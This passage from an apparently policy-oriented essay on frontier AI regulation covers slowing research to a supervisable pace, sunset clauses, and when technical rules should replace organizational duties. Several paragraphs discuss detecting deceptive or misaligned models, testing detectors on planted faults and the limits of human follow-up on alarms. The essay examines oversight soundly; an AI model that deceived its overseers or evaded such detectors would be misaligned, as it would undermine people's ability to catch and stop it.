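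Speeding up the procedures will help a little. Software can raise an alarm in seconds and automatically pause work until someone responds. But a person still has to decide whether to resume, and a hurried decision may be no better than none. Slowing the research to a speed that people can supervise is more reliable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for doing this. One company cannot easily slow down alone while its rivals continue, so this objection is probably the hardest to meet with rules about a single company's management.

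### When a technical rule should take over

If organizational requirements stand in for a technical rule that nobody can yet write, lawmakers should decide in advance how to replace them, because a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. Seth and Sankarapu expect that once governments accept an easy form of evidence, later laws will tend to require it again. Auditors and compliance departments will also have built their work around the old requirements.

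One solution is an expiry date. ARI's whole regime would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and each part would be reviewed in the later years. This would force a decision, but a divided Congress might let the law expire before the problem was solved. Nine years is also a long time in AI, since nine years ago OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT model. The blueprint partly deals with this by having the regulator update its standards periodically.

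SB 3444 would have ended as soon as federal law imposed overlapping requirements. Overlap is a poor test because a weaker federal rule could displace a stronger state one. ARI's test is better because complying with the federal rule satisfies a state requirement only if the federal rule is at least as protective. The same test could govern the change from organizational to technical rules. A regulator could review each organizational requirement every two years and retire it only when a technical rule offered at least as much protection.

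Some requirements could change soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where experts agree on a solution but companies have not implemented it. Giving tests internet access they do not need is a problem of the second kind, and a specific rule could address it now. Scientists have not yet agreed on how to detect a deceptive model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory disclosure is the right first step while AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

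To count as proven, a method would need to work for outsiders as well as for its inventors. If a detector caught all 59 faults planted in a test, one could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such faults (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). But natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The detector may also fail on the next generation of models, so regulators would have to repeat the test.

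How the organizational requirements should then change depends on what the method does. If it is a detector that lowers *m* to 0.05 and *i* stays at 0.5, the risk is 0.0525, and perfect follow-up would lower it by about 90%, to 0.005. Duties to act on warnings would then be more useful than they are today, and a legislature that repealed them because the technical problem looked solved would waste most of the detector's value. But if the method prevented misalignment and lowered *a* to 0.001, perfect follow-up would lower the risk by only 0.0002, a hundredth of the reduction in the original example, so the legislature could repeal many of the duties.

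Coglianese and Crum think some form of management duty will always be necessary, even alongside specific technical rules. This seems right as long as the best available method is a detector, because someone still has to stop the model when the detector flags a problem.
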